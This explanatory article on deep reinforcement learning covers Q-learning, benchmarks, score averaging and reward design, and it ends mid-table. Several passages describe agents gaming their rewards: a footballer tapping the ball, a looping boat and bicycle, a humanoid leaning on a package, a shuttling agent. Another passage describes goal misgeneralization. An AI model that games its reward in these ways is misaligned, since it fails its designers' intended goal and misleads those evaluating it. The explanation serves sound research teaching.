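# General-purpose deep reinforcement learning agents and the design of their rewards

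## Agents, rewards and three kinds of generality

A general-purpose deep reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns many tasks by trial and error, using one architecture and one learning procedure for all of them. It works from raw observations, such as the pixels of a screen, without a hand-written description of what they contain. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. "Deep" refers to the many-layered neural networks that do the learning. Such agents have learned to play video games and board games and to control robots. The same family of methods now helps train the large language models that write code and operate software.

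The designers of such an agent choose its tasks and write its reward, and training produces its behaviour. If the reward poorly matches what they intended, a better learning algorithm may only make the agent better at something they didn't want.

### Learning from reward

The agent, here a neural network, is the system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is what the agent acts in, such as a game, a simulator, a robot's surroundings or a sandbox for running code. A task is an environment plus a goal for the agent to achieve in it. At each time step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the company DeepMind trained agents on old video games. The observation was the screen image, the actions were the moves the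 game allowed, and the reward was the change in the score. An action in such a game may lead to a reward only thousands of time steps later, which is a large part of why the problem is hard.

An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would therefore do badly. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

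Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains its effect. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps but only 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route gives a higher return. γ also determines how far ahead the agent plans. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a reward a minute away adds almost nothing to the return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Tasks that do end, such as a game that runs until the player is out of lives, are divided into episodes.

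An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Its value function estimates the return it can expect, either from a state s, written V(s), or after taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a). Q is useful because it gives the agent a policy directly, by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

How does an agent estimate a sum of rewards that it has not yet received? The formula for the return has a useful property. Everything after the first term is just the next step's return, multiplied by γ, so Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. The value of an action must therefore equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next, averaged over whatever chance does in between. This is the Bellman equation, and an agent can use it as a correction rule after every single step:

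Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, and the step size η (eta) sets how much of that difference the update removes. The method that applies this update is called Q-learning.

Murphy runs it on a corridor of three cells, S1 at the top, S2 in the middle and S3 at the bottom. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode; leaving by the top ends it too and pays nothing. Set γ to 0.9 and η to 1, and start every Q at zero. In the first episode the agent wanders, and nothing changes until it happens to step down out of S3. Then the update gives

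Q(S3, down) ← 0 + 1 × [ 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 ] = 1.

In the second episode it steps from S2 down into S3. That move earns no reward, but the best action in S3 now has a value of 1, so

Q(S2, down) ← 0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9.

An episode later the same arithmetic reaches the top cell, where 0.9 × 0.9 makes 0.81.

| After episode | Q(S1, down) | Q(S2, down) | Q(S3, down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
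| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward's effect on the value estimates has spread backwards by one cell per episode. Detours get values too. The value of moving up from S2 settles at about 0.73, below the 0.9 for moving down, so the agent ends up taking the shorter route. That preference comes from the discount. With γ at 1, both moves in S2 would have a value of 1, because a detour still reaches the exit, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter route. With γ at 0, only the last step would have any value. A step size of 1 works here because each action in the corridor always has the same outcome. Where the same action can lead to different outcomes, a smaller η averages over them. With η at 0.5, the second update above would have moved the estimate from 0 to 0.45.

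The corridor also shows why an agent has to explore. Until it first reaches the exit, all its values are zero, so they cannot guide its choice of action. A common remedy is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. This is enough in a corridor of three cells, but when rewards are sparse, meaning almost every action earns zero, random moves may never lead to a reward the agent can learn from.

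Q-learning is one of several families of reinforcement learning methods. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when high returns followed them. Model-based methods train a world model to predict the results of actions, then use it to plan or to practice in simulation.

### What a network adds, and what one frame leaves out

The corridor needs a table of six numbers, one for each cell and move, but a table can't work for screen images. Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the agent four frames at a time, a total of 28,224 pixel values. If each pixel can take 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has nearly 68,000 digits. No table could hold that many entries, and no agent would meet the same input often enough to fill them in.

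A neural network replaces the table with a function that takes the pixels and uses a set of adjustable weights to estimate Q for every action. Training squares the bracketed term from the Bellman update and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, rather than overwriting one table entry. Because all inputs share the same weights, what the network learns from one screen carries over to similar screens, including ones the agent has never seen. The network also learns which features of the image matter for predicting return, which engineers had earlier chosen by hand for systems of this kind. However, sharing weights means that each adjustment also shifts the estimates that serve as targets for other adjustments, which can make training unstable.

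Pixels also pose a problem that a larger network cannot solve. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, and a single frame shows only part of it. A still image from Pong, the table-tennis game, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and the right move for the paddle depends on the ball's direction. Two different states can produce the same image. This is called perceptual aliasing. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where the same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different action.

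When a single observation doesn't reveal the full state, the usual solution is to let the policy depend on past observations too. Mnih and colleagues did this by stacking the last four frames into one input, from which the network can infer the direction and speed of moving objects. But four frames cover less than a second of play, so the agent can't use anything it saw earlier. Recurrent networks carry an internal memory from step to step and can in principle retain information for longer.

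### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

Authors call agents "general" on quite different grounds, and the differences decide what a result is evidence for.

The most modest claim of generality is about the algorithm. Its designers fix the architecture and all the settings, such as the learning rate, then train a new network from scratch on each task. DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), uses the same settings on every benchmark, in two and three dimensions, with discrete actions, like joystick moves, or continuous ones. Only the learning procedure carries over from task to task. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that when DeepMind trained its deep Q-network (DQN) agent on one Atari game, the resulting network could not play another well. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, presented DQN as the first demonstration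 of a "general purpose learning agent", which is a fair description of the learning procedure but not of any single network it produced.

A stronger claim is that one network, with one set of weights, performs many tasks. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm, though it learned mostly by imitating recorded behaviour and not from reward. Such a network has to determine which task it faces, either from the observations or from an instruction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines the policy as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), which is the probability of an action aₜ given the history hₜ of observations and actions and the task g. The aim is a single policy whose total reward is high on average over environments and tasks. High scores on the training tasks would not show that the network had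 learned anything they have in common, because a large enough network could store what amounts to a separate policy for each.

The strongest claim is that the network handles tasks it never trained on. Zhu's requirements for a generalist agent include coping with unseen environments and tasks. Google DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 (2025), which uses the language model Gemini to follow instructions in three-dimensional games, in games left out of its training. How much such a test proves depends on how new the task is. Many games generate their levels at random, and an agent that copes with new levels has generalised across environments, which Murphy separates from coping with unfamiliar states inside one environment. But a new level of a familiar game keeps the rules, the controls and the reward, all of which may change in a different game.

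### Three goals that can come apart

So far we have treated the reward as a stand-in for the designers' goal. Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Murphy says that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if some reward would express what the designers want, they still have to find it, and the agent still has to learn it.

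In an example from Murphy, the designers of a simulated footballer want it to win matches, which is the intended goal. The agent rarely wins while it is still clumsy, so they give it 1 point for every touch of the ball. These points are the specified reward, the one the training procedure actually uses. This reward looks helpful but can backfire, because the agent may learn to touch the ball, move away and touch it again repeatedly instead of trying to win.

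Now add a detail. Suppose the ball was white in every training match and nothing else on the pitch was. An agent directed at the ball and an agent directed at white objects would have earned exactly the same reward, and nothing in the reward could have told them apart. Give the trained agent an orange ball and an opponent in white boots, and it may chase the boots. Touching white things is then its learned goal, meaning what its behaviour is in fact directed at, as shown when the situation changes. Chasing boots earns nothing under the specified reward and does not win matches either. (The word "goal" describes a pattern in behaviour here. It makes no claim about desires inside the network.)

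An agent trained on a reward can end up pursuing something else, because the reward affects the network only during training, when it is used to adjust the weights. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and the agent runs without any reward, following whatever rule it learned from the training situations.

The two faults need different fixes. The pointless tapping comes from a bad reward and is a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high specified reward in a way that fails the intended goal. The designers can see the tapping in training and rewrite the reward. Rewriting the reward would not fix the problem with the boots, because the reward did not depend on colour, but training with balls of many colours might. Researchers call this second fault goal misgeneralization, in which the reward was right in training but the agent still competently pursues the wrong goal in new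 situations.

### From DQN to language-model agents

Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN in 2013 and tested it on seven Atari games. A fuller version, tested on 49 games, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, the agent received only the pixels, the available actions and the score. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with one algorithm in 2017. Two years later, MuZero added Atari games and learned its own model of the environment. *Learning to Play* records that by 2020 researchers had an agent for 57 Atari games, with a meta-controller that steered learning differently in different games.

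All of these systems trained a separate network for each game. In 2022, Gato instead trained one network to play many games, but DreamerV3 still trained a separate network for each in 2023. Over the same years, developers were also applying reinforcement learning to language models. At first the rewards came from human judgements of the models' answers. From about 2024, developers increasingly used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

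Zhu suggests starting from such models because learning from scratch by trial and error may require too many resources. DQN's network began with random weights, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on internet-scale text, which is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Zhu credits this sequence of training with broad abilities in reasoning and using tools. The terms in this section still apply to the resulting agents of 2026. The observation is the text so far, including instructions and tool output. The action is the next piece of text, which may be a command to run. The reward often comes from a grader, an automatic process that scores the agent's output or behaviour. Atari games already have a score, but developers of language-model agents usually have to build the grader themselves.

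## Choosing the tasks, the interface and the score

Even when a game comes with a score, researchers must still choose which games to include, what the agent sees, which controls it has, how long it may train, and how to combine dozens of results into one figure. Any of these choices can change which of two agents looks better.

### What the main collections test

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, so that a program can read the screen and move the joystick. The usual test set is 57 games, and its great strength is that nobody designed them with learning algorithms in mind. For years, agents failed to master four of the games, though an agent can fail all four and still have an excellent average score. According to MIT Technology Review, an agent must try many strategies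 in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall before one works. In Solaris and Skiing, the reward can come so late that the agent struggles to learn which moves led to it.

Many Atari games show the whole playing field on screen. DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional levels that DeepMind released in 2018, shows only what is in front of the agent, so the agent needs memory to find its way back to places it has seen. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, consists of 16 simple games, including the platform game CoinRun. A program generates the levels of each game at random.

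The DeepMind Control Suite, or DMControl, tests whether an agent can make a simulated body run, swim or balance. Each action is a list of numbers that drive the body's joints. Meta-World has 50 tabletop tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pulling a lever. Its tasks give a dense reward, meaning some feedback at nearly every step, but researchers usually judge the agent by whether it succeeded, so an arm that earns reward by hovering near the drawer handle still scores zero. Both collections are several years old but still in use. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) takes models trained on 70 tasks and adapts them to ten new ones from these two collections.

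Minecraft tests whether an agent can carry out a long task. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools, in a landscape that differs from game to game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that this takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Most of these collections came out of work on agents that learn one task at a time. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) combined 159 existing tasks with 41 new ones into MMBench, a benchmark for training a single agent on all 200 at once. They set aside another 20 tasks for testing.

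| Part of MMBench | Tasks | Numbers in the state | Numbers in an action | Steps per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 21 | 3–78 | 1–12 | 500 | dense or sparse |
| DMControl Extended | 16 | 3–19 | 1–7 | 500 | dense or sparse |
| Meta-World | 49 | 39 | 4 | 100 | dense |
| ManiSkill3 (robots) | 36 | 10–42 | 1–12 | 25–500 | dense or sparse |
| MuJoCo (movement) | 6 | 4–105 | 1–8 | 50–1,000 | dense or sparse |
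| MiniArcade (small games) | 19 | 4–44 | 1–2 | 200–500 | dense or sparse |
| Box2D (flat physics) | 8 | 8–24 | 2–4 | 500 | dense |
| RoboDesk (robot arm) | 6 | 73 | 5 | 100 | dense |
| OGBench (reaching goals) | 12 | 9–42 | 2–8 | 100–1,000 | dense |
| Atari | 27 | 128 | 3 | 1,000 | sparse |

### Levels and worlds the agent has not seen

An agent that trains and tests on the same fixed levels may have memorised them. Procgen lets researchers train agents on a limited set of levels and test them on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues, who built it, found that agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on new levels as on old ones. The original Meta-World has the same weakness because its goals stay in fixed places, so *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision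 Transformer* (2025) randomises the goal positions in all 50 tasks.

A level generator varies only what its author thought to vary, but learned simulators might go further. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced on 27 October a model that generates an interactive world, with sound, in real time from a written description or an image. Further typed prompts can change the weather or add a character while the simulation runs. Google DeepMind presents such worlds as places to train and test agents, and had already used an earlier version, Genie 2, to create tasks that its game-playing agent SIMA had not met in training (Google DeepMind, 2024). Generated worlds are useful for testing because an agent can't have trained on a world that didn't exist until the test began.

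Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives a current limit of about a minute of continuous interaction with a generated world and warns that visual details and objects can drift. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, the diamond task alone takes nearly 17 minutes. A generated world also has no score counter. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* describes tests of SIMA in which the simulator had no information about the agent's goal, so someone outside the simulator had to decide whether the agent had reached it.

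*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports a more awkward problem in a much smaller learned simulator, trained on 200 tasks. When shown an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. This error is especially damaging to a test of generalisation because it replaces a new level with an old one. In other cases the model ignored the agent's actions, or put the ball back into play in Pong just after a point. The errors clustered in situations that the training data rarely covered, which are the ones a tester wants to examine. Genie 4 may do better, but it would be sensible to repeat some of its tests in a conventional simulator. Hansen and Wang's task collection, MMBench2, includes a working simulator for each of its 210 tasks, ten of which were held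 out from training.

### What the agent sees and what it controls

DQN's 84-by-84 grey images saved computation, but shrinking a picture can erase a small ball, and removing colour can make two different objects look alike. MMBench offers colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Hansen and colleagues mostly trained without them, on state observations, which are lists of numbers such as the positions and velocities of a robot and the objects around it. When they added images and trained further, the average score rose only from 0.438 to 0.442, with a gain of 0.125 on RoboDesk and a loss of 0.029 on DMControl.

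State observations reduce the compute needed to compare agents, but they also include the positions of objects, which a camera-based agent would have to work out from images. The Atari state in MMBench has 128 numbers, the same as the number of bytes in the console's working memory, which holds facts that never appear on screen. Results from such observations are weak evidence about an agent that has to work from pixels.

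Most Atari agents use frame skipping, choosing an action only every fourth frame and repeating it in between. The console draws 60 frames a second, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second, and a reward one minute away is 900 decisions away instead of 3,600. At that rate, DQN's stack of four frames spans about a quarter of a second. Skipping can also hide objects. Mnih and colleagues had to skip fewer frames in Space Invaders because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth frame. This was the only setting they changed for a particular game, and the change required someone who knew what the game should look like.

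Other details give the agent information in less obvious ways. Many Atari agents train with a signal from the emulator that marks each lost life as the end of an episode. They can learn from it to avoid dying even where the score doesn't penalize it. Some agents get only the joystick moves that have an effect in the current game, instead of all 18, so they don't have to learn which ones do nothing. Hansen and colleagues give each task its own discount factor, which builds in some knowledge of how far ahead the agent must plan. These aids are legitimate, but they make the agent's task somewhat easier.

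An agent with one network for many tasks also needs inputs and outputs of a fixed size, which MMBench provides by padding and masking. The network always produces 16 action numbers. A Meta-World arm uses four of them, and the environment ignores the other twelve. A mask of four ones followed by twelve zeros marks the positions in use, so that training does not adjust the network for the ignored outputs. MMBench pads state observations to 128 positions and masks them in the same way. The mask also carries information about the task. Only Atari fills all 128 positions, so the network can identify an Atari game from the mask alone. Padded borders around an image can also reveal the task.

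Keyboard and mouse avoid the padding, because every computer game already accepts them. They also let researchers train on recordings of people playing. But a simple act like crafting a pickaxe then takes a series of small cursor movements. DreamerV3's Minecraft environment had single actions for crafting and made blocks break faster, whereas *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* trains an agent that uses the mouse and keyboard throughout. Because of these differences, the two agents faced different tasks, although both obtained diamonds.

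### Telling the agent its task

Sometimes the observation is enough to show what the agent should do. The screen in Pong, for example, identifies the game. In RoboDesk, however, the same desk, arm and objects appear in every task, so the agent can't tell from the observation whether to open the drawer or push a button. Hansen and colleagues found that an agent given no information about the task scored 0.371 on average, while one given a sentence of instructions scored 0.438. A task number worked about as well as the sentence.

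A number identifies a task without describing it, so the agent cannot have learned what a new task's number means. A sentence can describe a new task in familiar words, but unfamiliar words in it can lower performance. Hansen and colleagues tested their agent on robot tasks with unfamiliar objects. When the instruction correctly named the object to push, the agent succeeded in 0.3% of trials. When they replaced the name with "cube", which was wrong but familiar from training, it succeeded in 21%. In tasks that involved picking things up, the correct word worked better, with 10.5% success compared with zero for "cube". If each task always comes with the same sentence, the agent can treat that sentence as a label, much like a number, so a high score on the training tasks does not show that it understands instructions.

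Sentences can also be ambiguous. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, use logical formulas instead. One of them reads

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green)

where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or", ∧ "and", U "until" and F "at some point from now on". The agent must keep out of the magenta and yellow zones until it reaches blue, and must then get to green at some point. A program can check whether the agent did this, which is much harder for "go to blue, then green, and be careful". The benchmark's environments also report at every step which of the named conditions currently hold. An agent that uses this report no longer has to recognise for itself that it has entered the blue zone.

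### One figure for many games

A good score in one Atari game is a few dozen points and in another it is hundreds of thousands, so adding raw scores makes no sense. The human-normalised score puts them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

The normalised score is the agent's lead over random play divided by a reference human player's lead over random play, expressed as a percentage. In the 2015 DQN results for Breakout, random play scored 1.7, a professional games tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a normalised score of 1,327%. In Video Pinball, the scores were 16,257, 17,298 and 42,684. DQN scored only about two and a half times as many points as the tester, but its normalised score was 2,539% because the tester's lead over random play was so small.

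Outliers like these make the choice of average important. Take an agent with the following scores on eight games: 10, 20, 60, 80, 110, 150, 400 and 3,170%. The mean is 500%, although seven of the eight scores are below that. The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth scores, is 95%. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest, here 60, 80, 110 and 150, which gives 100%. So the same agent is five times as good as the human, slightly worse, or exactly as good. The averages also respond to quite different improvements:

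| Change in the scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500% | 95% | 100% |
| The best game doubles to 6,340% | 896% | 95% | 100% |
| The two worst games fall to zero | 496% | 95% | 100% |
| The 80% and 110% games each gain 20 points | 505% | 115% | 110% |

The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median and excludes the outlier. But it also excludes the games the agent cannot play, which is a serious omission when the agent is supposed to be general. Results on DMLab-30 often use a capped mean, which counts every score above 100% as 100%. The capped mean for these eight games is 71%, and it rises only if the agent improves on games where it still scores below the human.

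The choice between mean and median can change which agent ranks higher. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one network trained on 26 Atari games with 26 networks each trained on a single game. The single network has the higher mean but the lower median. The paper attributes the low median to a few games that are unusual or hard to explore. This is only a partial explanation, because the median depends on how many scores fall below the middle, not on how far below they fall.

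MMBench averages scores between 0 and 1, so no single game can dominate the mean, but the scores measure different things. In Meta-World, 0.5 means that the agent succeeded in half its attempts. In DMControl, where the return can be at most 1,000, it means a return of 500, which could be a runner moving too slowly. In some tasks, no agent may be able to reach 1. Meta-World supplies almost a quarter of the 200 tasks and MuJoCo 3%, so skill with one robot arm strongly affects the mean. It is therefore better to compare agents on each of the ten domains separately.

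### How many runs, and how much practice

Two training runs of the same algorithm can end with quite different scores, because the network's starting weights and the agent's exploration are random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, measured how much this matters on Atari 100k, a test on 26 games that allows little practice. They trained each algorithm 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small samples of those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs would have reported.

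Noise widens the error bars and also reshuffles the games around the middle of the ranking, so the expected median depends on the number of runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 by 3 percentage points, while SPR's average lead over a rival was only 8 points. A paper with five runs and a paper with 100 could therefore report improvements of different sizes even if neither contained a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable comparison of medians would take roughly 50 to 100 runs, which few research groups can afford.

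Repeated runs take even longer on larger benchmarks. Training on all of MMBench takes 11.2 days on one RTX 3090 graphics card, so 50 runs would take a year and a half on that card. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only five runs and reports 95% confidence intervals. The intervals are more informative than an average alone, but five runs can't show much about rare failures.

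The ranking can also depend on how much experience the agents get. Atari papers traditionally allow 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play. Atari 100k allows 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, which is under two hours. Agent57 needed around 80 billion frames, over 40 years of play, to pass the human reference in all 57 games. An algorithm that learns a lot from each frame should do well in the two-hour test, but a slower learner may overtake it later. The short budget is more relevant when training wears out a robot, and the long one when it runs in a simulator that costs almost nothing.

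Hansen and colleagues trained their MMBench agent, Newt, for 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task on average. Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that training for that long can hide which method learns efficiently, so their main test uses 10 million steps. Their agent, MR.Q, beats Newt in that test and stays ahead in longer runs of up to 50 million steps. These results are good evidence for MR.Q at those training lengths, but they don't show which agent would be better at the full 100 million.

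Newt's budget also leaves out the training needed to produce its demonstrations. The agent starts with 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, which came from 200 specialist agents trained for 5 million steps each. Together they trained for a billion steps, ten times the stated budget. Someone starting on a new set of tasks can't fairly ignore this training unless they already have demonstrations.

### Is Atari a fair test?

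The original Atari games are almost entirely predictable. The same moves from the same start produce the same results, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. In 2018, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a remedy. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. A memorised sequence of 20 moves, each lasting one frame and different from the one before, then has only a 0.3% chance of running as planned, so the agent has to watch what happens and react. Scores with and without sticky actions are not comparable, although tables sometimes mix them.

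The human baseline in the human-normalised score was also weak. DQN's reference player had about two hours of practice per game and played episodes of at most five minutes, without sound. "Superhuman on Atari" has often meant better than a player with this little practice. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff et al., 2019) used world records instead. On Video Pinball, where the record is about 89 million points, DQN's normalised score falls from 2,539% to 0.03%. This comparison is harsh on DQN, because its games stopped after five minutes while record holders could play for hours. But Toromanoff and colleagues also removed the time limit, and Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, still scored below a tenth of the record on most games.

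The emulator also pauses after each frame until the agent has chosen an action, so an agent can plan for ten seconds before each move without being penalized for the delay. John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, made this a main criticism in a talk in May 2025. His team had connected a learning agent to a physical console, with a camera pointed at the screen and motors moving the joystick. In this setup, the game keeps running while the agent computes, and each action takes effect a little late. Carmack argued that such delays badly hurt algorithms that do well in the emulator. The reward is also harder to obtain, because the system has to read the score from the camera image.

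## Writing a reward by hand

After choosing the tasks and a score, a designer still has to decide what number the agent receives as its reward at each step. The obvious choice is the score itself, though an agent sometimes gets a better score by learning from a different reward. Designers who try to write such a reward often get it wrong.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as a search. The designer fixes a learning algorithm, an environment and a measure of success F, which is separate from the reward. Training on a candidate reward R produces a policy, π(R), and the designer scores that policy with F. In the notation of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, slightly simplified, the aim is to find

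best reward = argmax over R of F(π(R))

or, in words, the reward whose trained policy scores highest on F. Nothing here requires R to describe the goal.

Singh and colleagues showed how different R and F can be, using a simulated animal on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can't eat while it is thirsty, and after it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. F counts the steps on which the animal is fed, so drinking alone adds nothing to it. They tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning one number to each combination of hunger and thirst, and ran each agent for 75,000 steps.

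| State of the animal | Measure of success F | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward gives a hungry animal 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included some penalty of this kind, but its size mattered. Some rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agent drank a lot and ate little. Copying F directly, with a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent's value estimates start near zero. When ordinary steps give a small negative reward, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it tries those too. A reward of zero doesn't encourage this exploration.

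Given enough time, Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so the extra terms matter mainly because the agent has limited time to learn. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish two roles for a reward. It can define the task, and it can leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it sooner. Most problems with hand-written rewards come from using one number for both roles.

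### Four common rewards

| Reward | What it makes easier | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | The game already supplies it, often many times a minute | The agent may collect points without finishing the game |
| Success only: 1 for success, otherwise 0 | Stating the task | Any method of succeeding counts, and the agent may never succeed by chance |
| Progress at every step | Learning which actions help | The agent may keep making progress and never finish |
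| Cost per step | Learning to take short routes | Ending the episode early may beat completing the task |

A game's score is meant to entertain players and may have little to do with winning. For example, an agent in a boat race, discussed later, went round in circles collecting points. Scores also differ so much in size between games that DQN's designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which causes other problems.

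A success-only reward is sparse. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared it with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards on 12 simulated tabletop tasks from ManiSkill. Agents trained on success alone succeeded in 17% of attempts, while agents trained on the dense rewards succeeded in 74%. But dense rewards get harder to write as tasks get longer. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, such as a basketball lay-up, agents trained on hand-written dense rewards succeeded in only 8% of attempts.

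Task success also only loosely describes what people want. One of these tasks required a humanoid to push a package to its destination with both hands. Early in training on rewards written by a language model (a method covered in the next section), the humanoid delivered the package every time, but by leaning its torso on the box.

A penalty for each step is meant to make the agent hurry, but it can make ending the episode early better than reaching the goal. Suppose that each step has a penalty of 0.1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a pit next to the agent ends the episode. If the goal is five steps away, walking there has a return of 0.25 and jumping into the pit has a return of −0.10. If the goal is ten steps away, walking there has a return of −0.26, so the pit is the better choice.

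### A progress bonus that goes wrong

Progress bonuses fail in a less obvious way. Put an agent in a corridor, two cells from a goal that pays 1, and add a bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the goal. Stepping back costs nothing, and γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets

0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.85.

Another agent steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever. It collects the bonus on every second step, so its return is

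0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63.

Shuttling is the better policy under this reward, and a better learning algorithm would find it sooner. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and the agent learned to ride in a loop.

A smaller bonus would help. In this corridor, finishing gives the higher return if the bonus is below about 0.27. But if the designer later raises γ to 0.99 so that the agent plans further ahead, the limit drops to about 0.02, so a seemingly unrelated change can make a safe bonus unsafe.

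Another remedy is to cap the total bonus. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language-model agents that search for documents and then answer a question. The answer is scored from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the correct one. Progress in finding the right documents is also scored from 0 to 1, then multiplied by 0.25 and added as a bonus. However long the agent searches, the bonus can't exceed 0.25, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. When several attempts at a question all fail, the bonus still separates those that found something useful from those that didn't. But it can also rank a partly correct answer above a better one. An answer worth 0.3 with a perfect search gets 0.55 in total, more than an answer worth 0.5 with no useful search. Before training, the researchers applied several bonus weights to 3,840 saved attempts to see how often each changed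 the ranking, a check that takes little computation and that others could copy.

### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't change which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

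γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding extra reward to guide learning is called reward shaping, and this version is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts exactly the same amount. The same happens with s₂, s₃ and every later state. After n steps only two terms remain:

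γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, γⁿ shrinks the first term to zero. If the path ends, the designer can make the first term zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. Either way, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

If the potential in the corridor is −0.5 for each cell of distance from the goal, it is −1 at the start, −0.5 one cell further on and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.55, the step into the goal earns an extra 0.5, and a step back to the start reduces the reward by 0.4.

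| Policy | Goal reward only | With the 0.5 bonus | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
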